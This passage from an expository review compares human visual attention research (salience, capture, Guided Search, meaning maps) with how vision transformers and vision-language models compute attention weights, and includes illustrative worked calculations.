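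The human score of 73% is also an indirect measure of detection. After participants reported seeing the target, they chose between two pictures that both fitted its name. Tsotsos and colleagues used the accuracy of this choice, assuming that people detected the target at least as often as they chose correctly, although guessing alone would be right half the time. Potter and colleagues also report how often people said they had seen a target that was present. The average was about 70% for those who read the name after a six-picture sequence, so the assumption slightly overstates human detection, but not by enough to change the overall result.

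The most important limitation of these experiments is that the animals were already near the point of gaze, where a viewer has little to gain by selecting a region. The results show that people did not need to select one in that case, but not what happens when a picture has its subject near an edge. Drewes, Trommershäuser and Gegenfurtner (2011), in *Parallel visual search and rapid animal detection in natural scenes*, varied the number of places where an animal could appear and recorded where people moved their eyes. The number of possible places made almost no difference to how quickly people responded, which suggests that they searched the whole scene at once. This is further evidence against checking places one by one, but it does not rule out salience, because a saliency map also processes the whole scene at once and would select the animal immediately if it stood out most.

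Tsotsos and colleagues limit their conclusion to rapid categorisation by people. They accept that salience helps determine where the eyes move next, and that computer vision systems may benefit from processing only the most salient parts of an image. They also allow that selection might build up gradually during recognition instead of happening before it, which the deeper models' good scores could suggest. A better model of early selection may yet appear, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with newer saliency models, so the scores cover only models published up to 2016. A newer model might select more animals, but if it still only picked the highest point on a map, it would have the same difficulty with an empty beach.

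### Recognising scenes while attending to something else

If people can recognise only what they have selected, as in Koch and Ullman's model, they should struggle to recognise a scene when another task holds their attention elsewhere.

*Rapid natural scene categorization in the near absence of attention* (Li, VanRullen, Koch and colleagues, 2002) tested this. Participants saw five letters at the centre of the screen, either all the same or a mixture of rotated Ts and Ls, and had to say whether one differed from the rest. While the letters were visible, a photograph flashed for 27 milliseconds at an unpredictable place about 6 degrees from the centre. A patterned image then covered the photograph. Participants also had to respond if the photograph contained an animal.

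The five participants averaged 76% correct when they judged only the photographs. None did significantly worse when they also had to judge the letters, and their letter scores did not drop significantly either. With both tasks, they took 608 milliseconds to respond to the photographs instead of 491, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to the difficulty of preparing two responses. The results were similar when people looked for vehicles.

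Much simpler tasks gave the opposite result. The researchers replaced the photograph with either a single T or L or a half-red, half-green disc, and asked people which letter it was or which side was red. People scored 74% and 78% when they did these tasks alone, but only 51%, no better than guessing, when they also had to judge the central letters. The disc result fits Treisman and Gelade's theory that people need attention to combine colours with positions. But the theory does not easily explain why people could recognise an animal in a photograph without attending to it, since the photograph has far more features to combine.

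Participants might have briefly shifted their attention to the photograph and then back to the letters. To check, the researchers shortened the time available for the letters by 66 milliseconds. Accuracy on the letters fell from 77% to 66%, so even a brief shift of attention should have noticeably lowered accuracy. However, the study tested only five people, two of them authors, who had usually trained for more than ten hours.

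Cohen, Alvarez and Nakayama (2011), in *Natural-Scene Perception Requires Attention*, replied that such tasks had not fully occupied people's attention. They gave participants more demanding tasks, which APS's *New Research From Psychological Science* describes as following moving discs and watching for a particular number in a stream of characters. When a scene such as a mountain unexpectedly appeared in the background, people perceived it less well, and the effect was greater when the task was harder. Even when people knew they had to judge both the scene and the main task, they recognized the scene less well if the main task was demanding enough.

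The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. According to *Guidance of visual attention by semantic information in real-world scenes*, Cohen and colleagues proposed that some processing of a scene happens without attention and can influence a decision about its category, but that becoming aware of the scene takes at least a little attention. *Demystifying visual awareness* offers another explanation, that there is a limit to how complex a decision people can make. Two tasks together form a single, more complex decision, so a drop in performance doesn't necessarily mean that attention never reached the scene.

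In *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* (Kumar and Srinivasan, 2026), participants looked for an X or an N in a ring of letters on top of a scene, then said whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. When the other letters were all Os, which made the search easy, participants classified 79.4% of the scenes correctly. When the other letters varied, this fell slightly, to 76.9%. In a second experiment, the figures were 79.7% and 76.6%. Attention therefore helps people recognise scenes, but accuracy stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing even when the letter task was harder.

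These experiments test whether recognition needs attention, not whether salience directs attention. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a single photograph appeared suddenly in an otherwise empty part of the screen, so it stood out and had little competition there. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* argues that isolated pictures are the right choice for testing recognition, because the neurons that respond to particular objects cover large areas of the view, and several objects at once would interfere with one another. Because of that interference, a result from isolated pictures cannot show how people deal with a crowded scene. Even if recognition did need attention, that would not confirm early selection, since a viewer could spread attention over a whole scene without first choosing its most conspicuous spot.

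## What guides human attention besides salience

Experiments on brief glances test only part of the case for early selection by salience. Psychologists have also studied selection in hearing and in longer visual searches. Evidence against a strict early filter appeared within a year of Broadbent's book.

### When selection happens

In 1959, Neville Moray tested whether people take in the meaning of speech they are not following. He asked them to repeat aloud what they heard in one ear while their own name occurred in the other. *Examining the Auditory Selective Attention Switch in a Child-Suited Virtual Reality Classroom* reports that about 30% of listeners shifted to the other ear on hearing their name, both in Moray's work and in a later replication. Broadbent's theory would not predict this, because his filter selects sounds by their physical properties, and a name spoken in the same voice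 as the words around it has no physical property that would get it past the filter.

The share of people who notice their own name varies. *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem* reports about 50% in every condition, and cites another study in which only 3% of older adults (average age 72.5) were likely to notice. *Attention capture by own name decreases with speech compression* measured response times instead. People sorting words into categories slowed down by more than 100 milliseconds when they heard their own name, but not when they heard other names. The effect shrank with repetition.

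These results are evidence against a filter that blocks all meaning, but they don't show what should replace that theory. Most of Moray's listeners missed their own names, and a listener whose attention had briefly wandered to the other ear would hear a name even if the filter were strict.

Anne Treisman proposed that the filter weakens unattended speech rather than blocking it. In her attenuation theory, a listener needs very little evidence to recognise her own name, so a weakened signal can be enough, while most other words are lost. Deutsch and Deutsch (1963) proposed late selection, in which the brain works out the meaning of everything before selecting what is relevant.

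Nilli Lavie's load theory offers a way to reconcile early and late selection. It holds that people process irrelevant items when the main task leaves capacity to spare, and exclude them early when it does not. In an experiment Lavie published in 1995, participants decided whether an x or a z was in the middle of the screen. The target appeared either alone or among five other letters, and participants had to ignore a further letter above or below. When this letter was the wrong answer, such as a Z when the target was an x, it slowed people who saw the target alone, so they must have identified it. It had little effect on people who had to find the target among other letters.

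Brain recordings suggest that a demanding task can remove an early response to salience. McDonald, Tay and Carson (2025), in *Re-examining electrophysiological evidence for proactive suppression of salient visual distractors*, describe an experiment by Sawaki and Luck that used arrays of eight letters. When one letter had a different colour, it produced a distinctive electrical response over the side of the head opposite the letter, starting about 100 to 120 milliseconds after the array appeared. Sawaki and Luck then added four tiny squares near the point of gaze and asked people to watch for one with a gap in a particular side. The odd-coloured letter no longer produced the response. But the squares also kept attention in a small area, so the difficulty of the task may not fully explain the result.

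People doing a demanding task can still take in some of what surrounds it. In Kumar and Srinivasan's scene experiments, a harder letter search lowered accuracy on the background scene only slightly. But a demanding task can also make people miss something very conspicuous. Zhao and colleagues describe a well-known study in which people counted basketball passes in a video, and half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

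### Goals, past experience and scenes

Folk, Remington and Johnston (1992), in *Involuntary covert orienting is contingent on attentional control settings*, tested whether a viewer's task changes what attracts attention involuntarily. Just before each search display, a cue appeared at one of the possible target locations, but it gave no useful information about where the target would be. If people responded more slowly when the target appeared somewhere else, the cue had probably drawn their attention to the wrong place.

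A sudden flash captured people's attention when they were looking for a target that also appeared suddenly, but not when they were looking for a target with a distinctive colour. When Folk and his co-authors used a coloured cue, it slowed people more if they were looking for a colour than if they were looking for a sudden onset. They concluded that an item captures attention only if it matches what the viewer is set to find, a hypothesis called contingent capture. The shift of attention is still involuntary, since attending to the cue did not help anyone.

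Goals can also be broader than a single colour. Zelinsky and colleagues found that people searching for a teddy bear look first at objects that resemble one. *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021) describes a similar result for a whole category. People looking for any of up to 16 animals did not attend to coins or flags, but they did attend to clothing, perhaps because a crumpled garment is shaped roughly like an animal.

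In 2012, Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes proposed selection history as a third influence on attention, beside salience and goals. It covers more than the places where people have found targets before. For example, people find a red item among green ones faster if the previous target was also red. They also find targets faster in displays they have seen before, even when they do not notice the repetition. If people earn money for finding red items, red things later attract more of their attention. Wolfe cites an experiment in which reward also reduced the extra time that each additional item added to the search, which suggests that reward does more than speed up the response after the target has been found.

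Wolfe considers these effects modest compared with those of scene knowledge. Someone looking for sheep in a photograph of a country estate can ignore the sky and the roofs, even if the clouds are white and fluffy, because sheep are not found there. Viewers can grasp the rough layout of a scene from an exposure of 100 milliseconds or less. More specific knowledge takes longer to apply, as when someone looking for a toothbrush first finds the bathroom sink.

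### Guided Search, a model of the priority map

Wolfe's model, Guided Search, combines these influences in a priority map. The first version, from 1989, was a response to evidence that people searching for a combination of features often do better than feature integration theory predicts. If the target is a purple 2 and half of the items are purple, people can ignore the other half, which halves the time that each extra item adds to the search.

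In the sixth version of the Guided Search model, the priority of each place is a weighted average of five influences: salience, the features of the target, the history of recent searches, reward, and the structure and meaning of the scene. Attention goes to the place with the highest priority.

In the display of eight green bars and one red bar, the red bar has a salience of 1 and each green bar has a salience of 0.125. Suppose a viewer is looking for a green bar, and the goal adds a score of 1 for green and 0 for red. If salience and the goal count equally, each green bar has a priority of (0.125 + 1)/2 = 0.5625 and the red bar has 0.5, so a green bar wins. If salience counts for 60%, each green bar drops to 0.475, the red bar rises to 0.6, and attention goes to the red bar first. These weights are only an illustration, but they show that the same salience map can produce either goal-driven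 selection or capture by an irrelevant item, depending on the weights.

In Guided Search, attention selects about 20 items a second, or one every 50 milliseconds. Recognising an item takes more than 150 milliseconds, so at least three must be being processed at once. Wolfe compares this to a car wash, where cars enter one at a time but several are inside together. Evidence about each selected item builds up until the item can be classified as a target or a distractor. A separate signal also builds up, and the viewer stops searching when it reaches a threshold. This threshold falls after the viewer correctly reports that there is no target and rises after a miss.

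Guided Search assumes a much weaker memory for rejected items than Koch and Ullman's network does. It prevents only about four to six of them from being immediately reselected. In one experiment, Horowitz and Wolfe moved all the items to new positions every 100 milliseconds, which should have made it impossible to keep track of rejected ones, but people found targets as efficiently as when the items stayed still.

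Guidance is also coarser than perception. People can easily see that a line is tilted half a degree from vertical, but the line has to differ from its neighbours by roughly 10 to 15 degrees to guide attention. Guidance also depends on categories, such as whether a line is steep. A line tilted 10 degrees to the left is easy to find among lines tilted 50 degrees to either side, because it is the only steep one. If the whole display is rotated by 20 degrees, the angles between the lines stay the same, but the search becomes harder because the target is no longer the only steep line. A map computed only from differences in angle would not predict this change.

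Wolfe cites evidence that even guidance by colour, a simple feature, needs 200 to 300 milliseconds to become fully effective. *Guided visual search is associated with target boosting and distractor suppression* (2025) found a similar delay in early visual cortex. When people knew the colour of the letter they were looking for, responses there favoured that colour over the distractors' colour after about 200 milliseconds.

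Selecting items one at a time is too slow to explain how people categorise a photograph within 150 milliseconds. Wolfe's Guided Search model therefore has a second pathway, which extracts the general character of a scene without selecting any item. A viewer can learn from it that an animal is probably present without knowing where. In the model, identifying a particular object still requires selecting it.

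The model is only partly implemented as a computer program. Wolfe simulated how items pass through recognition and how a search ends, using a task in which the priority map made no difference. He did not simulate the map itself, which would also have required models of early vision and scene understanding. Other researchers have adapted parts of the theory. *Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* (2026) predicted response times with simplified versions of the model, each using a single feature to guide the search.

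### Whether salient items capture attention against a viewer's goals

Psychologists have argued for more than 25 years about whether a sufficiently salient item always captures attention. In a 1992 experiment by Jan Theeuwes, participants looked for a circle among diamonds and reported the orientation of a line inside it. They were slower when one of the diamonds had a unique colour, even though colour was irrelevant to the task. Theeuwes concluded that the most salient item draws attention first, whatever the viewer intends.

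Supporters of contingent capture argued instead that participants might have been looking for anything unusual, since the circle was itself the odd one out. In 1994, Bacon and Egeth mixed in trials with several different shapes, so participants had to look for the circle in particular. The unique colour then no longer slowed them down.

In *Direct Evidence for Active Suppression of Salient-but-Irrelevant Sensory Inputs*, Gaspelin, Leonard and Luck (2015) measured how much attention each of six shapes received. On 70% of trials, participants looked for one of the shapes and reported which side of it contained a dot. On the other 30%, letters appeared briefly inside all six shapes, and participants reported as many as they could. Letters in shapes that had received more attention should be easier to report.

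In one experiment, people searched for the odd shape out, and a distractor with a unique colour slowed them by 65 milliseconds. They reported 26.6% of the letters inside it, compared with 14.7% of those inside ordinary distractors. In a second experiment, each person looked for one particular shape among various shapes, and the unique colour no longer slowed the search. People reported 9.6% of the letters inside the uniquely coloured distractor, compared with 15.4% for ordinary distractors, which shows that the salient item received less attention than the items around it.

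Gaspelin, Leonard and Luck interpret this as signal suppression. On their account, a salient item automatically produces a signal that would attract attention, but the brain can suppress the signal before attention moves. Later experiments found the same pattern in eye movements. Even the fastest, about 175 milliseconds after the display appeared, went to the uniquely coloured item less often than to an ordinary distractor.

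*Progress Toward Resolving the Attentional Capture Debate* (Luck, Gaspelin and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by researchers, including Folk, Remington and Theeuwes, who support signal suppression, contingent capture or stimulus-driven selection. They agree that certain items, such as sudden onsets and colour singletons, automatically generate a priority signal, which captures attention if the viewer has no control setting. They also agree that people can prevent capture if their attention is suitably prepared. The first point required a change to the original theory of contingent capture, and the second required a change to the theory of stimulus-driven selection.

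Researchers still disagree about how salient an item can be before suppression fails. Theeuwes argues that mixing the shapes makes every item less conspicuous, so there may have been no strong signal to suppress. Wang and Theeuwes repeated the letter experiment in 2020 with different numbers of items and found suppression with four items, none with six, and capture with ten. Gaspelin and Luck reply that they have observed suppression with six items, and that the same kinds of colour singleton do capture attention when people search for anything unusual.

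The debate could easily become circular if researchers assumed that any item people ignored was not salient enough to capture attention. *Progress and remaining issues*, a response to commentaries on the joint statement, calls for an independent measure of salience. In *The attentional capture debate*, Lamy (2021) criticises the joint statement for glossing over important differences between the theories.

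Another explanation for why salient items sometimes fail to capture attention is that a difficult search makes people narrow the area they attend to, so the salient item produces no signal. Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck (2023) object in *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures* that people in many of these experiments processed the display's features well enough to find the target's shape. They could hardly have done so if they had excluded those features beforehand.

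Recent work has weakened some of the evidence for suppression. Sawaki and Luck had interpreted the early electrical response to an odd-coloured letter as a sign of suppression. McDonald and colleagues repeated their task, then asked a new group to search for the odd letter instead of ignoring it. The response appeared in both groups, so it probably reflects salience. McDonald and colleagues also point out another possible explanation for the letter reports. When someone is looking for a green shape, the brain may boost all green items, which would put a red one at a disadvantage without suppressing it. This would explain why the red item's disadvantage disappears when the ordinary distractors do not share the target's colour.

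Something other than salience affects selection whether the brain suppresses red or boosts green, though the difference matters for theories of attention. It is less clear whether intending to ignore a distractor is enough. Gaspelin and Luck argue that suppression depends on experience, because telling people the distractor's colour before each trial does not help them ignore it. *Inhibitory control prevents attention capture* (2022), however, concluded that people could decide on the spot whether to attend to a salient item or ignore it, based on a task in which they had to withhold their response to it on half of the trials. Heuer and Schubö (2025), in *Cueing distractors is effective when the incentive to suppress is high*, likewise report that advance warning can work if people have enough reason to use it.

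Suppression does not always require a predictable distractor, according to Drisdelle, Zivony and Eimer (2025) in *Unpredictable singleton distractors in visual search can be subject to second-order suppression*. *Within-trial and across-trial distractor rejection mechanisms* (2026) describes the wider dispute as "still alive", while noting growing evidence that practice reduces interference from salient distractors.

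### Meaning maps and deep saliency models

The capture experiments use simple shapes, which have little meaning. In 2017, John Henderson and Taylor Hayes introduced meaning maps to study attention in photographs of scenes. They cut each photograph into small overlapping patches and asked people online to rate how meaningful each patch was, without seeing the rest of the scene. A patch containing an eye might score high, while a patch of blank wall would score low. The combined ratings form a map that researchers can compare with a saliency map and with where other viewers look.

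Henderson and Hayes found that their meaning maps accounted for about half of the variation in where people looked, compared with somewhat more than a third for a conventional saliency map. The two maps overlapped heavily, because meaningful things often stand out. After the researchers controlled for this overlap, only meaning still helped explain where people looked.

Marek Pedziwiatr and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2021. They compared meaning maps with several saliency models and found that DeepGaze II predicted fixations better than the meaning maps did. They also found that people looked more at an object when it did not belong in the scene, but neither the meaning maps nor DeepGaze II predicted this increase.

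DeepGaze II uses knowledge of objects as well as local contrast, so the first result does not restore salience as the main explanation. DeepGaze II's success shows that a model can predict gaze without human ratings of meaning. The second result shows that the ratings in meaning maps miss the part of meaning that depends on the rest of the scene. A toaster shown as an isolated patch is equally meaningful whether it comes from a kitchen or a bathroom, although it is surprising only in the bathroom.

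### What a stimulus-driven early selector can produce

A purely stimulus-driven selector always responds to the same display in the same way. It therefore can't reproduce the results of Folk and colleagues, in which the same kind of cue attracted attention or didn't, depending on what people were looking for. It also can't explain how people decide on the spot to ignore an item, or why they favour a colour that once brought a reward or look longer at a toaster when it is in a bathroom. In hearing, it can't explain why people respond more to their own name than to someone else's.

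The low letter scores for the uniquely coloured shape are also a problem. Theeuwes may be right that mixing shapes makes the colour less conspicuous, but that would explain only why the item lost its advantage. If selection favoured local contrast, the only red item should not rank below the green ones.

A selector that uses only salience can reproduce pop-out, and attentional capture when a viewer has no particular aim. It can explain why an irrelevant colour slows a search for an odd shape, and why a conspicuous item captures attention among ten. Because meaningful things often stand out, it will also predict many of the places people look in photographs.

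A selector based on salience would need only a small addition to show some effects of experience. In Theeuwes's revised theory, people learn, without intending to, that distractors often appear in a certain place, and anything that appears there becomes less salient to them. A selector with this kind of memory could ignore a frequent distraction without representing any goal, but it still couldn't change what it selects when someone asks it to look for a different colour.

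## How a transformer computes and uses attention weights

A transformer computes its attention weights with matrices learned in training, whereas a saliency map needs a fixed rule for what stands out. Depending on the learned matrices, the same attention formula can give higher weights to patches that are alike, patches that differ, or neither.

### From an image to tokens

The vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues divides an image H pixels high and W pixels wide into square patches P pixels on a side, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image divided into 16 by 16 pixel patches has 196 of them. Each of these patches contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to produce the patch's token, a vector of fixed length. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three versions,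 the token also has 768 numbers.

A token made this way describes what is in the patch but not where the patch is. As *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out, attention would be insensitive to the layout of the image. If the patches were shuffled, each would still get the same update. The network therefore adds to each token a position embedding, a learned vector for the patch's place in the grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, nearby places had similar vectors, as did places in the same row or column.

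The network also adds a class token, which starts as a learned vector and does not belong to any patch. This brings the total to 197 tokens. The class token exchanges information with the patches in every layer, and the classifier at the end uses only the class token's final state.

### Queries, keys and values

In each layer, the network multiplies every token by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens, including its own. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value goes into the update. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole computation as one formula:

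Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

- **Q, K and V** are matrices that contain the queries, keys and values, with one row for each token.
- **QKᵀ** contains a score for every pair of query and key. The score is their dot product, which means multiplying the first number in the query by the first in the key, the second by the second, and so on, then adding up the results. The raised T means that K is turned on its side so that the multiplication works.
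- **d** is the length of each query and key, which is 64 in ViT-Base.
- **softmax** turns each row of scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for the row, so the weights are all positive and add up to one.
- **V** comes last because the weights multiply the values. The output for each token is a weighted average of all the values.

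Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. With d = 64, scores of about 8 are common. Since e⁸ is nearly 3,000, a token with a score of 8 would get nearly 3,000 times the weight of a token with a score of 0. Dividing both scores by √64 = 8 reduces that ratio to 2.7. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores make training difficult because small changes in the parameters then barely change the weights.

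The dot product measures how well a query and a key match. The network computes queries and keys with different matrices, so two identical tokens can have a query and a key that do not match at all. Mehrani and Tsotsos, in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, describe the dot product as a measure of similarity between representations, which holds for queries and keys but not necessarily for the tokens they are computed from.

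### Attention weights for eight green items and one red

The display of eight green bars and one red shows how much the attention weights depend on the matrices. Suppose each bar fills one patch, and ignore the class token and the position embeddings. Suppose also that, after the division by √d, two bars score 2 if their colours match and 0 if they differ. The softmax exponentiates these scores, giving e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1.

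A green item's query matches eight keys, including its own, so the total for its row is 8 × 7.39 + 1 = 60.1. In that row, each green item gets a weight of 7.39/60.1 = 0.123, and the red item gets 1/60.1 = 0.017. The red item's query matches only its own key, so the total for its row is 7.39 + 8 = 15.39. In that row, the red item gets a weight of 0.480 and each green item gets 0.065.

The red item receives an average attention weight of 0.068 across all nine queries, and each green item receives 0.116. The red item gets the least attention even though it is the most salient, with a score of 1 on the saliency map against 0.125 for each of the others. Most of the attention it receives comes from its own query.

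If we reverse the scores, so that a match scores 0 and a difference scores 2, the red item receives an average weight of 0.429. A small change to one matrix can reverse them. Suppose a green token is the vector (1, 0), a red token is (0, 1), and we omit the division by √d. If the query matrix doubles a token and the key matrix leaves it unchanged, a green query is (2, 0), and its dot product is 2 with a green key, (1, 0), and 0 with a red key, (0, 1). If the key matrix instead swaps the two numbers, a green key becomes (0, 1) and a red key becomes (1, 0). A green query then scores 0 with green keys and 2 with the red one, although the display, the tokens and the formula are the same.

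Other matrices would produce weights that depend on neither similarity nor difference. For example, a red key could score 2 with every query, and a green key could score 0.

| Scoring rule | Weight on red from a green query | Weight on red from the red query | Average weight on red | Average weight on each green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match 2, difference 0 | 0.017 | 0.480 | 0.068 | 0.116 |
| Match 0, difference 2 | 0.480 | 0.017 | 0.429 | 0.071 |
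| Red key 2, green key 0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.065 |

In this display, the last rule gives the red item even more weight than the rule that favours difference does. But it does so because the item is red, not because it stands out. In a display of eight red bars and one green, the last rule would give the green bar a weight of only 0.017, while the rule that favours difference would give it an average of 0.429.

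These figures come from scores we chose for illustration, not from a trained network, and the size of the gap depends on those scores. With a match score of 5 instead of 2, the red item would receive an average weight of 0.106 and each green item 0.112. The order stays the same for any match score above zero, but the gap almost disappears when the score is large, because the red item then gives nearly all its weight to itself.

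The query and key matrices affect the score only through their product. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) split this product into pairs of directions, where each direction stands for some combination of features. A token with a large component along the first direction of a pair gives a high score to tokens with a large component along the second. If the two directions are nearly the same, tokens give high scores to others like themselves. If the directions are at right angles, the high scores go to tokens with unrelated features, and if they are opposite, to tokens with opposite features. Pan and colleagues found all of these patterns in trained vision transformers, with similarity generally mattering more in early layers.

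One token can also score highly for another but not the other way round. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) separates the product of the matrices into a symmetric part, which captures mutual similarity, and an antisymmetric part, which captures these one-way relations. The two weights in a pair can differ even when the scores are symmetric, because the softmax normalises each query's row separately. Under the first rule in the table, a green item's weight on the red one is 0.017, but the red item's weight on each green one is 0.065.

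A network could also compute attention weights without comparing pairs. In *Rethinking Query-Key Pairwise Interactions in Vision Transformers*, Li and Liu (2022) proposed "key-only attention", which computes the weights with what they call a saliency gate. They wanted to reduce the amount of computation, which then grows only in proportion to the size of the input. Despite its name, the gate does not necessarily pick out what differs from its surroundings, since a gate that always favoured red would also be "key-only".

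### From weights to the next layer

The weights set how much each item's value contributes to the mixture the network computes. Suppose each value records only the item's colour. When matching colours score 2, the mixture for a green item is 98% green. The mixture for the red item is 48% red and 52% green, because the eight small weights on the green items add up to more than the one large weight on the red item.

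The network adds this mixture to the old token instead of replacing it, so the red token changes from (0, 1) to (0.52, 1.48), which is still mostly red but now contains some green. Mehrani and Tsotsos describe the general effect as shifting a token's interpretation towards those of more compatible tokens.

When a difference scores 2, the mixture for each green item is 48% red. A large weight on the red item therefore copies some of its colour into the eight green tokens, rather than singling it out for further processing.

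A layer performs several of these computations in parallel, one in each attention head. ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices and produces 64 numbers for every token. The network joins the 12 results into a vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by another learned matrix, and adds the product to the token's existing vector. Vaswani and colleagues introduced multiple heads because a single head would average different kinds of information from different places.

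Next, a small network processes each token separately and adds the result to that token. The updated tokens go to the next layer, which computes new queries, keys and values from them. ViT-Base has 12 layers, and ViT-Huge, the largest version, has 32. After the first layer, each token contains information from the rest of the image as well as from its own patch.

The heads in a trained network differ in how far they reach across the image and in what they match. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance between patches that exchange information, and found that some heads in the lowest layers attended to most of the image while others attended mainly to patches near the one they were updating. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* examined whether heads match patches by content or by position, using 5,000 photographs and two models, one trained with labels and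 one without. It separated each token into a part that depends only on its place in the grid and a part that depends on the particular image. Some heads mainly matched content with content, others matched position with position, and others combined the two. Interactions that involved content were the strongest overall.

If a head matched only by position, so that each patch gave most of its weight to the patch on its left, it would produce the same weights for every picture. Its attention map would look much like one from a head that matches colours, because attention maps show how much weight each patch gets but not why.

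### How attention weights differ from a saliency map

Itti and colleagues' program produces one saliency map for an image. ViT-Base produces 28,368 sets of attention weights for an image, one for each of the 197 tokens in each of the 12 heads of each of the 12 layers. A researcher who wants one heat map has to choose among these sets or average them, and the result depends on the choice. Even in the nine-item example, which has one head and one layer, a green query and the red query produce different maps.

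A saliency map ranks places so that a winner-take-all network can choose one and set the rest to zero, whereas attention weights are proportions in a mixture. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every token contributes at least a little to every update. Even when the red item has the largest weight in a row, 0.480, the other eight items together supply more than half of the mixture.

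In Koch and Ullman's model, only the features of the selected place reach the central representation where recognition begins. A vision transformer, by contrast, keeps every patch. A patch that receives very little weight in one layer still has its own token, which the network updates and passes on, and the patch may receive a lot of weight in a later layer.

Some newer language models restrict which tokens a query can use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that takes images and text, in which most layers combine nearby tokens with a limited number of high-scoring entries from the rest of the input. This is closer to selection, but each query has its own list, so an entry that one token's update leaves out can still contribute to another's.

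### Cross-attention

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens. In cross-attention, the queries come from one input and the keys and values from another. The original transformer used cross-attention for translation, with queries from the unfinished translation and keys and values from the source sentence. The formula is the same for both kinds of attention. If the queries come from T text tokens and the keys and values from N image tokens, the weights form a table with T rows and N columns.

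Cross-attention lets text influence which parts of an image get the most weight. In the nine-item display, suppose the query for the word "red" scores 2 with a red key and 0 with a green one. The red item then gets a weight of 0.480 and each green item gets 0.065. If the query for "green" scores 0 with a red key and 2 with a green one, the red item gets 0.017 and each green item gets 0.123. The image and its keys stay the same and only the query changes, so the weights can depend on the task, unlike a purely stimulus-driven map.

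Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained models of this type to write captions. Each of four layers had eight heads, and each head compared each word's query with the keys of 196 places in the image. The models did two tasks: describing the whole picture and describing what a person in it was paying attention to. In the models with transformer decoders, the weights for the two tasks on the same picture correlated at only about 0.35. However, the researchers trained the models further for the second task, so the wording of the captions may not be the only cause of the difference.

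### How vision-language models use image tokens

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and usually produces text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes cross-attention as the typical way to combine the images and text. But *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) reports that most recent leading models instead insert image tokens among the text tokens, and the developers of several current models describe this design.

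A vision transformer usually processes the image first. A small network then converts the transformer's output into vectors of the same length as the language model's word tokens, often merging neighbouring patches. Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them in blocks of 16 to produce 256 tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash merges blocks of nine.

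According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the first version of Alibaba's Qwen vision-language models used cross-attention to compress every image into a fixed number of tokens before they reached the language model. Later versions instead merge each block of four patches into one token, so larger images produce more tokens. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that the model also adds information from three levels of the vision encoder to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model.

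Once the image tokens are in the sequence, the language model's ordinary self-attention handles them together with the words. A text token's attention weights are divided between image patches and earlier words, which share the same total. The language model also updates the image tokens in every layer. With cross-attention, the language model uses the image tokens but does not update them, which saves memory and computation. In a simulated video stream, Böhle and colleagues' cross-attention model could process 6.8 frames a second, compared with 1.2 when image tokens were inserted into the sequence. With the same training, the cross-attention model scored only a few per cent lower than the insertion model on most tests.

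The 12-billion-parameter model in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no separate vision encoder. It multiplies each 48-by-48-pixel image patch by a single learned matrix, adds position information, and passes the result to the language model. All attention between patches therefore takes place in the same layers that process the text.

In the standard design, each token can use only the tokens before it, so a question about an image can affect how the model updates the image tokens only if the question comes before the image. If the image comes first, the question can still affect the attention weights of later text tokens.

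## Reading attention weights as a map of what matters

Researchers were overlaying attention weights on photographs by 2015, five years before the vision transformer. Different methods produce similar pictures, with bright areas over a dimmed photograph, but the calculations behind them differ.

### How the heat maps are made

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built a system that writes captions for photographs. A convolutional network turns each photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of vectors, and a recurrent network produces the caption one word at a time. Before each word, the system weights and mixes the 196 vectors, as Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system did with the vectors for source words. To map the weights for each word, Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid 16 times and blurred it. They reported that the model learns to "fix its gaze on salient objects"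 as it produces the corresponding words.

A bright square on these maps shows only roughly where the information came from, because each of the 196 vectors draws on a large area of the photograph that overlaps with its neighbours' areas. The maps also omit a number by which the network multiplies the whole mixture to set how much the image contributes to the next word. The weights on a map therefore add up to one even for a word that hardly depends on the image.

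Xu and colleagues also trained the network with a penalty that pushed the total weight on each part of the image, over the whole caption, towards one. If the penalty had fully succeeded on a photograph of a woman throwing a frisbee, the maps for all the words would have added up to a uniform grey, however conspicuous the frisbee was. The map for a single word can still highlight the frisbee, but partly because of the words the network has already produced.

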